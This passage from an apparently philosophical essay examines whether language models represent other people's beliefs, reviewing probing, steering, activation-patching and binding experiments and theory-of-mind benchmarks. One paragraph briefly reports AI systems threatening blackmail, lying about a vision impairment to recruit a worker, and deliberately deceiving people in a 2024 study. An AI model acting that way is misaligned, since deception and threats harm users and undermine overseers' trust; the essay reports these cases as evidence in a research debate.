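Tiehen takes Pearl's view as given, though he acknowledges that other researchers, including Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, are more optimistic about causal reasoning in language models. However, Pearl's point applies to data like the church records, but text also contains people's conclusions about causes, such as the economists' explanation of the prayers, reports of experiments and accounts of plans that failed. Tiehen's own example of a sentence from which a model could pick up mental words, "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", states a cause. He can reply that a system without the concept of a cause would not understand "because", but Pearl's point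 about correlations doesn't settle whether a learner can acquire that concept from people's use of it.

Models also no longer learn only by passive observation. A model that edits a program and runs it gets feedback on the effect of its change. Training on human ratings works similarly, since the model gives several replies to one prompt and the scores reflect how differences in wording affect raters. Such training is much closer to do(prayer) than to the church records. However, it provides evidence about code and raters' judgements, and doesn't guarantee that the model acquires a causal theory of belief.

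Tiehen offers an alternative explanation of why models pass false-belief tests. Children must infer mental states, which they can't observe, whereas a model can observe words for mental states directly and learn which words accompany them. This explanation fits stories that describe what characters think. But the Sally–Anne story describes only where Sally went and what Anne did, and from these events a model must predict that Sally will look in the basket. A small network trained on Othello moves came to represent the board, which it never received as input, so training on sequences can produce representations of something the sequences never mention. The comparison with stories is imperfect because the moves fully determine the board, while a person's beliefs depend on much that a story leaves out.

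The best evidence on Tiehen's side comes from tests rather than from Pearl's argument. Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o lacks a causal model of minds. Their finding covers only one model, and they could have found that GPT-4o has such a model, which would have been impossible if Pearl's argument ruled out causal learning in every such network.

Tiehen also describes behaviour that would count against his view. He argues that a system with a theory of mind should use it constantly, by pleading, threatening and lying to get what it wants. He discounts two well-known cases from 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosopher that it could blackmail him, but did not act on the threat. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment while trying to recruit a worker, but Tiehen thinks it showed less initiative than the press reported. He concedes that a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues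 is relevant to his argument, since at face value it shows models deliberately trying to deceive people.

Manipulation is an odd thing to look for, though, because developers train chatbots not to manipulate. A system that used a theory of mind to be helpful would notice when a user had misunderstood something and explain it, as the chatbot in the server example did. Correcting a misunderstanding uses theory of mind as much as lying does, although a shallow method might produce the same behaviour.

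### What the words mean and what the states mean

Whether a model's outputs mean anything is a separate question from whether its internal states do. Goldstein and Levinstein set the outputs aside and argue that a model's activations can refer to things and be true or false. Borg and Tiehen both accept that the outputs are meaningful. But Borg denies that models have original intentionality, and Tiehen denies that they have any states about beliefs.

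Block's conversation machine shows that outputs can have meaning without the states that belief attribution requires, since its stored reply "the basket" is an English phrase with its ordinary meaning. A system could also have those states without producing meaningful outputs. Suppose an engineer scrambles the last step of a trained model, so that each word comes out as a random string and nobody can read its answers. The activations that had led to "basket" would still occur, vary with what Sally had seen and affect later layers as before, so if they represented her belief before the change, they would still represent it.

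A representationalist needs an account of a system's internal states, but inherited reference and bibliotechnism cover only its words. Searle's argument does apply to the states, because he held that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality. No experiment on a network's activations could prove him wrong, because he would say the same thing whatever the activations did. But experiments can change the mind of someone who thinks that a state represents Sally's belief if it carries the right information, has the right effects and has the function of doing so.

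## Do belief-carrying states cause the answers?

A language model could carry information about what Sally believes without using it, just as a student can guess the right answer without looking at notes that contain it. Researchers therefore probe a state to test the information condition, then change the state to test the use condition. Millière and Buckner explain the procedure with grammatical number, which is simpler than belief because nobody disputes the right answer.

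In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural, so the verb should be "are". The singular noun "cabinet" tempts a model that merely matches the verb to the nearest noun. To find out whether a model represents the subject's number, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Train a probe to tell singular from plural subjects by the model's activations, and try it on new sentences. If it is usually right, the activations carry information about number.
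2. Erase that information and leave everything else alone. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was relying on the information.
3. Examine the model's own mistakes. Suppose it continues with "is". If the probe reads the subject as singular, shift the activations until the probe reads it as plural. If the model now writes "are", the wrong value probably caused the mistake.

Lasri and colleagues did the erasing step in 2022 and found that it impaired grammatical agreement. Correcting a mistake goes further, because it assumes the state can be wrong and tests whether the error affects the system's output.

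The same test works for Sally's belief, but a mistake about it can have more sources. The model may have incorrectly represented whether she saw Anne move the marble, or it may have correctly represented that she missed the move and still inferred the wrong belief. A researcher could find out which happened by correcting one state at a time.

### Standards for the model's own beliefs and for attributed ones

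In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what an internal state must be like to count as one of a language model's own beliefs. They look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Each of their four standards can be met to varying degrees. The standards were written for a model's own beliefs, so the right-hand column below adapts them to beliefs that a model attributes to someone else.

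| Standard | The model's own belief | A belief it attributes to Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about settled facts | The state matches what Sally would believe given what she saw and heard, even if that is false |
| Coherence | A state that marks a sentence as true marks its paraphrases as true and its negation as false | The same holds among Sally's beliefs, but hers may contradict Anne's and the model's |
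| Uniformity | The same code marks truth in every subject area | The same code works for every character, and for beliefs about marbles, milk or train times |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write, and does worse when the state is wrong | Changing the state changes the answers about what Sally will do, but not those about where the marble is |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth. Nearly any list of settled facts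 allows this mistake, because its true sentences are also easy to check online and widely believed, and a probe could detect those properties instead.

This problem is easier to solve for Sally's beliefs, because a researcher can write as many stories as needed in which her belief differs from the marble's starting place. A test of the model's own beliefs can only use questions that people have already settled.

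Coherence needs more careful treatment because people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs, and a good attributer should be able to represent them. If the state representing Sally's beliefs were always perfectly consistent, that would count slightly against the system as an attributer.

It is easier to test whether a model uses the beliefs it attributes to others than whether it uses its own. True beliefs help an honest speaker and a liar alike, so a researcher has to know what a model is trying to do before predicting how changing one of its own beliefs should affect its output. By contrast, "Where will Sally look?" has a right answer once Sally's belief is fixed. This advantage disappears when the model has to act on the attribution instead of reporting it. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a model that correctly answers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, then offers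 the partner water. The model makes a sensible offer when told to consider the partner's state of mind, so it could use the information to answer a question but did not use it to negotiate without that instruction.

They also looked for the layers that carry this information. They ran one copy of a model on a dialogue, inserted its activations from a single layer into a second copy, and asked the second copy about the speakers' beliefs. The second copy did best with activations from early layers. With Llama-3-8B, it got 25% of one negotiator's beliefs right from layer 2 and 10% from layer 15. But early activations are still close to the words of the dialogue, and a whole language model is a powerful probe. The second copy could have worked out the beliefs itself, so the result is poor evidence that the first copy had done so by layer 2.

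### Reading and steering beliefs in 2024

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was the first well-known attempt to apply these tests to attributed beliefs. The paper studied two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, using stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't.

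They followed each story with a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the activity of every attention head at the last token. Each layer has several heads, which move information between tokens in parallel. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the sentence was true in fact and another to predict whether it was true according to the main character. Whether the sentence is true for Noor depends on both which milk it names and whether she saw the swap, so the second probe can't use either one alone as a shortcut.

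In Mistral, many heads carried the facts. Most did no better than guessing about the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. Zhu and colleagues then added directions taken from the probes to the model's activations while it answered two-option questions about what the character believes. Mistral's scores were:

| Change to the activations | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
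|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Add a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Add "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Subtract "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Add "true for the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The random direction had no effect, so the gains did not come from disturbing the network in general. But the direction that corresponds most directly to the character's belief had no useful effect either. Scores improved only when steering pushed the model away from the facts. One explanation is that Mistral had roughly the right information about the character, and steering weakened its strong tendency to answer with what was actually true. The last column supports this, because a model must answer differently depending on what the character saw to get both versions right.

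In a harder task, the model had to infer the character's belief from an action. The same steering raised the score on false beliefs from 22% to 44% but lowered it on true beliefs from 91% to 61%. On this task, steering seems mostly to have made the model more likely to choose whichever option was false.

Bortoletto and colleagues investigated the same kind of representation later in 2024. According to Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, they found that information about the facts formed in the earliest layers and information about a character's beliefs formed in the middle layers. This order would be expected if the network represents what happened before it computes who missed it. They also found that steering could substantially improve answers to belief questions.

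### When steering works but means little

Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, tried to explain why steering helps. They recorded the activations of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, as it processed belief questions followed by a right answer and by a wrong one. They made a steering vector from the differences and added it to the activations while the model answered 1,000 false-belief questions. The model's score rose from 32.5% to 46.7%.

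The questions had two options, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The steered model still scored slightly below that, and the steering vector came from the same benchmark as the test. Chulo and Joshi report that 217 answers changed from wrong to right. Since the net gain was 142, about 75 must have changed from right to wrong.

To see what else had changed, they trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as perceiving an emotion or questioning an assumption, on short first-person passages that Gemma itself wrote. Under steering, the probe for perceiving emotion detected its target in 1.73 more layers on average, while the probe for questioning detected its target in 1.24 fewer. They concluded that successful theory of mind in language models depends on emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning.

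That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. They did not suppress the emotion-related activity to see whether the gain disappeared, so the activity may be a side effect. The probes may also respond to something broader than emotion, such as text about a person's point of view. Noor's story is about milk, and it is hard to see how emotion would contribute to the answer.

A more basic reason this kind of steering can't identify a state that carries somebody's belief is that the experimenters add the same vector to every story. The vector is the same whether the character thinks the pitcher contains oat milk or thinks the plot of a book is thrilling, so it can't specify what any character believes. If it helps, it must be by changing how the model handles information it already has, just as reading glasses can raise someone's score on a written test about Sally without containing anything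 about Sally. The directions Zhu and colleagues added have the same limitation, although the activations their probes read do differ from story to story.

Better evidence would come from a change whose effect depends on the value the experimenter puts in, so that putting in "cupboard" moves the prediction to the cupboard.

### How Llama finds out what Bob believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments of this kind, mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from 2024. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, so the correct answer about Bob's belief about the cup is "unknown".

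The team first wrote out a procedure the model might be following. The procedure depends on ordering IDs, patterns in the activations that mark each item as the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.

The procedure uses these marks in an operation they call a lookback, which resembles a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of the ticket to the coat and gives the other half to the owner, and later uses the matching halves to find the coat. In the network, the half on the coat is called the address, the owner's half is the pointer, and the coat is the payload. Attention does the matching. When the network processes token t, the weight it gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

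exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here q_t is a vector computed from the activations at t, which include the pointer, k_s is one computed from the activations at s, which include the address, and d is the length of these vectors. When pointer and address match, the product is large and the attention head copies the payload from s to t. The model answers a question about Bob's bottle with two lookbacks:

1. In the binding lookback, the word "beer" carries the address "first character, first container", with the payload "first drink". The question mentions Bob and the bottle, which gives the last token the pointer "first character, first container". The two match, and the last token receives "first drink".
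2. In the answer lookback, "first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches an address at the word "beer", and this time the payload is the word itself.

Some stories also state whether one character can see what the other does. For these, the team proposed a visibility lookback, in which the model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own mark. When the model processes the words of the question, it uses that mark to fetch information about the character who was seen.

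### An answer that belongs to neither story

Prakash and colleagues tested the procedure by using activation patching on pairs of stories and comparing the new output with what the procedure predicts. Each experiment had 80 cases.

The best test concerns the pointer in the answer lookback. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee", the second drink. The other story reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla fills her cup with tea, then Bob fills his bottle with something else. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the final token of the second run into the original run. There were three plausible outcomes:

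- "Tea", if the copied activations already contain the answer.
- "Coffee", if they have no influence on the answer.
- "Beer", if they contain the pointer "first drink", because the original run would then look up its own first drink.

When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". From layer 56 on it answered "tea", so it must look up the word between layers 52 and 56. "Beer" is not the right answer in either run, and the copied activations could not have contained it, because the second story doesn't mention beer. The patch therefore changed which drink the model looked up in the first story.

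Other patches located the remaining parts of the procedure in Llama-3-70B:

| What the researchers replaced | Where | Layers at which the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of character and container | At the words for them in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | At the words for the drinks | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the right drink | At the final token | 34–52 |
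| The drink itself | At the final token | After 56 |
| Mark for who can see whom | At the visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Whatever the visibility lookback fetches | At the question and answer tokens | After 31 |

If the network uses this procedure, some patches should also have no effect. The address and the pointer both come from the ordering IDs at the names, so if a patch swaps those IDs and the network recomputes everything that depends on them, the address and pointer change together and still match. The answer should stay the same. If the researchers also hold the activations at the drinks fixed, the old addresses remain while the pointer changes, and the answer should switch to the other drink. The results fitted both predictions. For the same reason, between layers 24 and 31, patching only the visibility sentence or only the question did not change the answer, but patching both did.

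These experiments come much closer than steering does to showing that a state has the right causal role. The model uses the same procedure for stories built from 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks, so that procedure is a good candidate for the common cause that Davies's causal systematicity requires. But the model stores labelled pieces of information at several words and combines them when a question arrives, so it doesn't seem to keep a complete record of Bob's beliefs as it reads. The state that selects the answer means something like "the first drink", and it is about Bob's belief only because of how the network computed it.

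### What the lookback experiments leave open

No character in the main set of stories ever has a false belief. Each container is filled with one drink that never changes, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. An onlooker with only Phillips and Norby's factive theory of mind, which can represent ignorance but not error, could therefore answer every question.

Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated some of the patches on BigToM, where characters such as Noor do have false beliefs, and got similar results. The pointer to the answer appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59, and patches that reversed what a character had seen changed the answer as predicted. But the activation patterns that carried the pointer differed between the two sets of stories. The network apparently did the same job with different codes, which counts against it by the uniformity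 standard. The team calls this evidence preliminary because the BigToM stories did not allow all of the experiments.

The researchers also used only questions that the model had answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it meant they could not test whether its mistakes come from a wrong value in one of these states. The models did make many mistakes. Llama-3-70B was right about 95% of the time when the story had no visibility sentences and 92% when it did, while the 8-billion-parameter version was right 35% and 9% of the time. When the team added a third character, container and drink, none of their three main models reliably solved the stories with visibility sentences. Researchers could check whether the mark for who can see whom or the pointer to the drink is wrong in those failures, and whether correcting it fixes the answer.

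The researchers suspect that the visibility lookback fetches the ordering ID of the character being watched, but this is still uncertain. The effect weakened when they stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier parts of the story, which fits this idea. But in a story with only two people, a state that means "Carla" is hard to distinguish from one that means "the other person" or "everyone". The difference matters for belief attribution because at this step the network infers what a character knows from what they could see.

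The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, so it isn't specific to one network. All three models date from 2024, though, and the stories follow a few fixed templates. Many of the leading models of 2026 write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may infer beliefs partly in the written text, and patches to a single step would miss that part.

### States the network never enters

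A patch can also mislead because it puts the network into an artificial state. When Prakash and colleagues changed the marks at the names and froze the activations at the drinks, they created a combination that no story would produce. The network's response to such a state shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

The risk grows when researchers search for the part of the activations to swap. Steele and colleagues searched for a small slice of the activations whose replacement best changes the answer. In their example, the model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue. When they replace the slice with the one from a run in which she believes it is red, the model answers "red". Because the search selects slices for changing the answer, it can find one that the model doesn't normally use.

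Suppose, as a made-up example, that the activations at some point are just two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 1 when Sally believes the marble is in the basket and −1 when she believes it is in the box, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use b, and a negative b would make the model answer "box". In ordinary runs b is always 0, and the model gets its answer some other way.

The search could settle on the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The part of (1, 0) that lies along the diagonal is (½, ½), and for (−1, 0) it is (−½, −½). Replacing one with the other gives

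(1, 0) − (½, ½) + (−½, −½) = (0, −1)

Now b is −1, a value it never normally takes, and the answer switches to "box". The experiment seems to show that the model uses its record of Sally's belief, but the model never uses that record.

Steele and colleagues took several precautions against results like this. They compared each slice with random ones, which had no effect on the answers, and tested it on sentences they had not used to find it. A slice found using stated beliefs, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", also changed the answers when the model had to infer the belief from what a character had seen. In the models without instruction training, slices found with one kind of belief, stated or inferred, had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other kind. An accidental slice would be unlikely to transfer so well. Finally, they removed a slice from ordinary runs without replacing it, and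 concluded that the models rely on it in normal operation.

Removal is a weaker check than it seems, at least in the toy case. Taking the diagonal part out of (1, 0) leaves (½, −½), so b is again negative and the answer may still change. Swapping the whole vector exposes the error, because (−1, 0) leaves b at 0 and the answer stays the same. This favours the lookback results, since the patches to the answer lookback in Llama-3-70B worked whether the researchers swapped the entire vector at a token or only a slice. Swapping everything could bring other information along, but the answer "beer" in the drinks experiment shows that what mattered was the position in the story.

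Researchers can also collect evidence without intervening, by reading a state's value in ordinary runs and checking whether it predicts the network's answer to each story, including the wrong answers. They can then intervene to correct the network's mistakes. This intervention is less artificial than most because the network produced the wrong value itself, and the researcher replaces it with a value that the same state takes whenever the network gets a similar story right.

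## Do belief attributions recombine?

Changing a state inside a network can show that the state helps cause an answer about Sally, but not whether the network could attribute the same belief to Anne or a different belief to Sally. According to Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982), anyone who can think that a is F can also think that b is F and that a is G, for the other objects and properties they have ideas of. For example, someone who can think that the marble is red and that the box is heavy must also be able to think that the marble is heavy and that the box is red.

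Evans's constraint resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought is systematic, and according to *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) some philosophers treat the two as equivalent. But Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from an observation about minds to the conclusion that minds contain sentence-like symbols, whereas Evans's constraint is a condition on having a thought at all. If a system can respond to "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" but can do nothing with "Anne thinks the marble is in the basket", then on his view it doesn't really have the thought about Sally either. The constraint also doesn't require any particular architecture, so a network without symbols could meet it, and a symbol system could fail it if its program blocked some combinations.

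Philosophers disagree about how strong the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one. Even the strong version applies only to a reasonable range of objects and properties. That limit matters for belief attributions because "the marble thinks Sally is in the basket" combines familiar parts into nonsense, and a system's failure to make sense of it is not a defect.

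### A grid of attributions

The constraint suggests a test for belief attribution. Take two people, Ann and Bob, three attitudes (thinks, knows and wants) and two contents (that the marble is in the basket, and that it is in the box). These give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 attributions, such as "Bob wants the marble to be in the box". The other person can have an attitude to any of these, as in "Ann thinks Bob wants the marble to be in the box". That gives 36 more attributions, and another round gives 108. A system that combines parts can make all of them with two names, three attitudes, two contents and a way to nest attributions. A system that learned each attribution separately would probably be unable to make some of them.

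An experimenter can start with an attribution that the system handles well and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Before | After | What a failing system may have instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ann thinks the marble is in the basket | Bob thinks the marble is in the basket | A fact it knows only about Ann |
| Content | Ann thinks the marble is in the basket | Ann thinks the marble is in the box | A label such as "Ann is mistaken" |
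| Attitude | Ann thinks the marble is in the basket | Ann wants the marble to be in the basket | A bare link between Ann and the basket |
| Swapped roles | Ann thinks Bob knows | Bob thinks Ann knows | A list of who is involved |
| Nesting | Bob thinks the marble is in the basket | Ann thinks Bob thinks the marble is in the basket | A method that works only for beliefs about objects |

A test of swapped roles needs a story in which one attribution is true and the other false. Suppose Ann moves the marble to the box while Bob watches through the keyhole, and she doesn't notice him. Bob thinks Ann knows where the marble is, but Ann doesn't think Bob knows. If a system registers only that a question involves Ann, Bob, thinking and knowing, it will give the same answer when asked about either attribution.

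The constraint applies to the system's thoughts about Ann, not to Ann's own thoughts. People who attribute simple beliefs to a dog can recombine those attributions without supposing that the dog could think everything they can think about the dog.

### Correct answers and structured states

A system could pass this test without having states built from reusable parts. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is giving correct outputs for new combinations of familiar parts, from representational systematicity, which is having internal states built from those parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, but most tests offered as answers to them measure only behaviour.

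Psychologists who study animals have met the same problem. In one task, an animal sees two matching shapes and must choose another matching pair over a mixed pair, which seems to require a concept of sameness. Some animals solved it by responding to how varied each set was. Failure can also mislead, even on a well-designed task, because a system may lack structured states, or it may have them and lose the information at a later step, like a child who understands a question but doesn't want to answer it.

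Vegner and colleagues recommend a scale of difficulty that Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, as long as it has met each word in the same grammatical position before. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this inside embedded clauses. It is strongly systematic if it can handle words in positions where it has never met them. For example, a strongly systematic system could understand "Ann thinks Bob knows" even if it had met Ann only as someone other people think about. A large language model has probably read almost every common name in every position, so its success with Ann and Bob would demonstrate only the two weaker kinds of systematicity.

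### Tags that don't depend on the names

Evidence about representational systematicity has to come from inside the network. Much of it concerns binding, the way a network keeps track of which attribute belongs to which item. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the network attaches one tag, or binding ID, to both Alice and France and another to Bob and Thailand, and answers by finding the country with the same tag as the person.

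If so, the tag should be separate from the name. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to exchange the tags in one of the LLaMA models:

- With the tags left alone, the model was right 99% to 100% of the time.
- After they exchanged the tags on the two people, it was right at most 1% of the time, because it now paired Alice with Thailand.
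- After they exchanged the tags on the two countries instead, it was right at most 3% of the time.
- After they exchanged both, accuracy returned to 97% or more, because the tags matched again.

Making the same kind of change with random vectors had almost no effect. The same mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the two families studied, and tags taken from one task worked in others. But the mechanism is not universal, since one model solved a question-answering task by a different method.

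Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that tags like these reflect the order in which items appear. Their texts described the contents of seven boxes. In one, Box Z holds coffee, Box M a stone and Box H a map. In Llama-2-7B, the order of the boxes corresponded roughly to position along a single direction in the activations. When they moved the activations for "Z" one step in that direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. When they moved them two steps, it answered that the box contained the map. Larger steps led to later objects, though the model sometimes repeated or skipped one. Prakash and colleagues found the same kind of ordering tag in stories about what Bob believes a bottle contains.

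These results mainly support the view that a system can change the agent and the content of a belief attribution. A tag that links Ann to the basket would work equally well for Bob and the box. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates the tags from half of the items and tries them on the other half, a procedure that could make the test stricter. If the tags worked for characters that weren't used to estimate them, they could not be specific to particular names.

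But a tag that only marks which things belong together can't distinguish swapped roles. If a story contains both "Ann thinks about Bob" and "Bob thinks about Ann", a shared tag would group the same two people each time. The network must also represent who is doing the thinking.

### Roles that combine with new fillers

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks represent roles using Smolensky's method, which multiplies a vector for each role with a vector for its filler and adds up the results. They trained a simple model of this form to imitate a network's activations, then replaced the real activations with the imitations. With GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, accuracy on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

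The researchers also edited single roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the vector for "polite" as one describing the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the network responded as predicted 90.3% of the time. Editing a word's own activations was usually enough to replace the word, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited the activations of other words. Information about structure is apparently spread across several words, so a probe of one word could miss who is thinking about whom.

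Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a network might treat "Sally-as-thinker" as a single basic feature, unrelated to "Sally-as-thought-about". McCoy and colleagues tested a version of this possibility by withholding certain pairs while training their imitation. For example, "scientist" might never appear as the subject of a sentence. If the network treated each pair as a separate item, the training pairs would give no information about the missing ones. The imitation could then identify the leftover words but not where they went, so it would place n leftover words correctly only 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three words. It did much better than that for nearly all of the networks, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

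However, they withheld the pairs only from the imitation, not from the language model. The result shows that the network combines the roles and fillers it has encountered in a regular way, but not that it can handle a new combination. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail at this. In earlier experiments, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. A network may learn well-structured states for familiar combinations and no usable state for others, which would be a serious failure under Evans's constraint.

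They conclude that the networks are approximately but not exactly symbolic. Fodor's view requires exact symbols, but Evans's generality constraint doesn't. A system with somewhat noisy states could meet the constraint if it could still form the required thoughts.

None of these tasks involves attributing a belief, and "thinker" and "thought-about" may not behave like grammatical subject and object. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, propose a protocol for judging such claims. It assigns an explanation one of four verdicts: unsupported, present only (the information is there, but the network may not use it), causally used, or undetermined. They applied it to small T5 models they had trained to translate sentences into formulas that record who helps whom. The sentences included pairs in which the two people swap roles.

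The protocol classed a signal that binds people to roles as "causally used". It classed a set of alternative explanations, based on more distributed patterns, as "unsupported", though this verdict covers only the kinds of pattern listed in advance. The researchers also ran the protocol on 41 cases in which they already knew whether the network used a signal. In the 34 cases where it didn't, treating any readable signal as used gave the wrong verdict 13 times, relying on interventions without further checks did so 7 times, and the full protocol did so once. The full protocol gave the right verdict for all 7 signals that the network did use. So far they have tested it only on T5 models with artificial sentences, and it is least reliable at telling unused signals from used ones.

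Keeping separate records for separate people can also save space, which may explain why a network would learn to do it. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by simulated agents that respond to one another. They use "belief" to mean the network's own estimate of which hidden state an agent is in, not a belief that the network attributes to the agent. If each of N agents has nine possible states, a joint estimate of all of them takes 9ᴺ − 1 numbers, while separate estimates take 8N. For five agents, the joint estimate takes 59,048 numbers and the separate estimates take 40.

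For three to five agents, the networks' activations took up almost exactly as many dimensions as a separate estimate for each agent would. Replacing the estimate for one agent moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the ones the new estimate implies. But in a different system, where the researchers hid one agent's actions, separate estimates were no longer enough. The best possible predictor then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained networks also used more. Stories leave out a lot of what people do, so separate estimates may save fewer dimensions for a language model that reads about Ann and Bob.

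### How deep a question really is

Nesting is the hardest change in the grid to test, and You, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that earlier tests mostly measured it incorrectly. Researchers usually measure nesting depth by counting the mental verbs in a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" But if all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is the cake's new location, and a respondent can ignore three of the names.

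They therefore define a question's effective order. Take each chain of names that starts the question (Amy, then Amy and Ben, and so on) and find the latest event that settles what that chain believes. The effective order r is the number of different events:

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}|

Here s_j is the event for the first j names, and k is the number of names. When everyone watches the last move, all four chains depend on the same event, so r = 1. An invented story shows how the same question can reach r = 4:

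1. All four people see the cake on the table, and then Dan leaves.
2. Amy, Ben and Carol see it go into the fridge, and then Carol leaves.
3. Amy and Ben see it go into the cupboard, and then Ben leaves.
4. Amy puts it in the oven. Dan sees this through the window, and nobody notices him.

| Question | Latest event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | 4 | Oven |
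| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | 3 | Cupboard |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | 2 | Fridge |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | 1 | Table |

Dan's spying doesn't affect the effective order, but if he hadn't spied, he really would think the cake was on the table, and a model that skipped Amy, Ben and Carol would be right by luck. You et al. check for such coincidences separately.

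They applied the definition to the deepest questions in three existing benchmarks. Only 36.2% of those in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM had full effective order. Hi-ToM's deepest questions name four people, but their average effective order was 2.07, and in 85% of them the correct answer matched either the answer to a shorter chain or the object's real location. Usually the extra person had seen the same event as the others. In other cases the person had left the room but nothing relevant happened while they were away, or a single statement in the story settled several levels at once. In MoToMQA, the benchmark used in a report that language models match adults at higher-order theory of mind, no statement above the third published level had full effective order.

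### The fall in accuracy with depth

Their own benchmark, HopToM, has 1,000 questions with full effective order, 200 at each depth from one to five. You and colleagues decided who would see each event and who would know about it before they wrote the stories. The stories include deception, people who are present but not paying attention, and people who learn only later what someone else knew. Respondents have to produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

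The models were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 20 people also took part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Condition | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, answering directly | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Four models, told to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Four models, extended reasoning enabled | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
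| 20 people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The rows aren't exactly comparable. The direct answers cover stories in both prose and script form, the step-by-step answers cover only prose, and the people read just three stories. GPT-6 Sol had the highest scores among models answering directly, but it still fell from 92.0% at first order to 32.5% at fourth. You and colleagues suspect that the slight rise at fifth order results from how they built the questions. The deepest questions usually depend on one of the first events, so a model that simply names an early location may be right.

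The human results are weak evidence about human ability. The participants couldn't reread a story while answering its nine questions, whereas the models had the text available. People got only 58.3% of first-order questions right and did just as well at third order, which suggests that much of the difficulty was remembering the stories. With 20 participants and three stories, one confusing plot could shift a score considerably.

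### Evidence for a shorter chain

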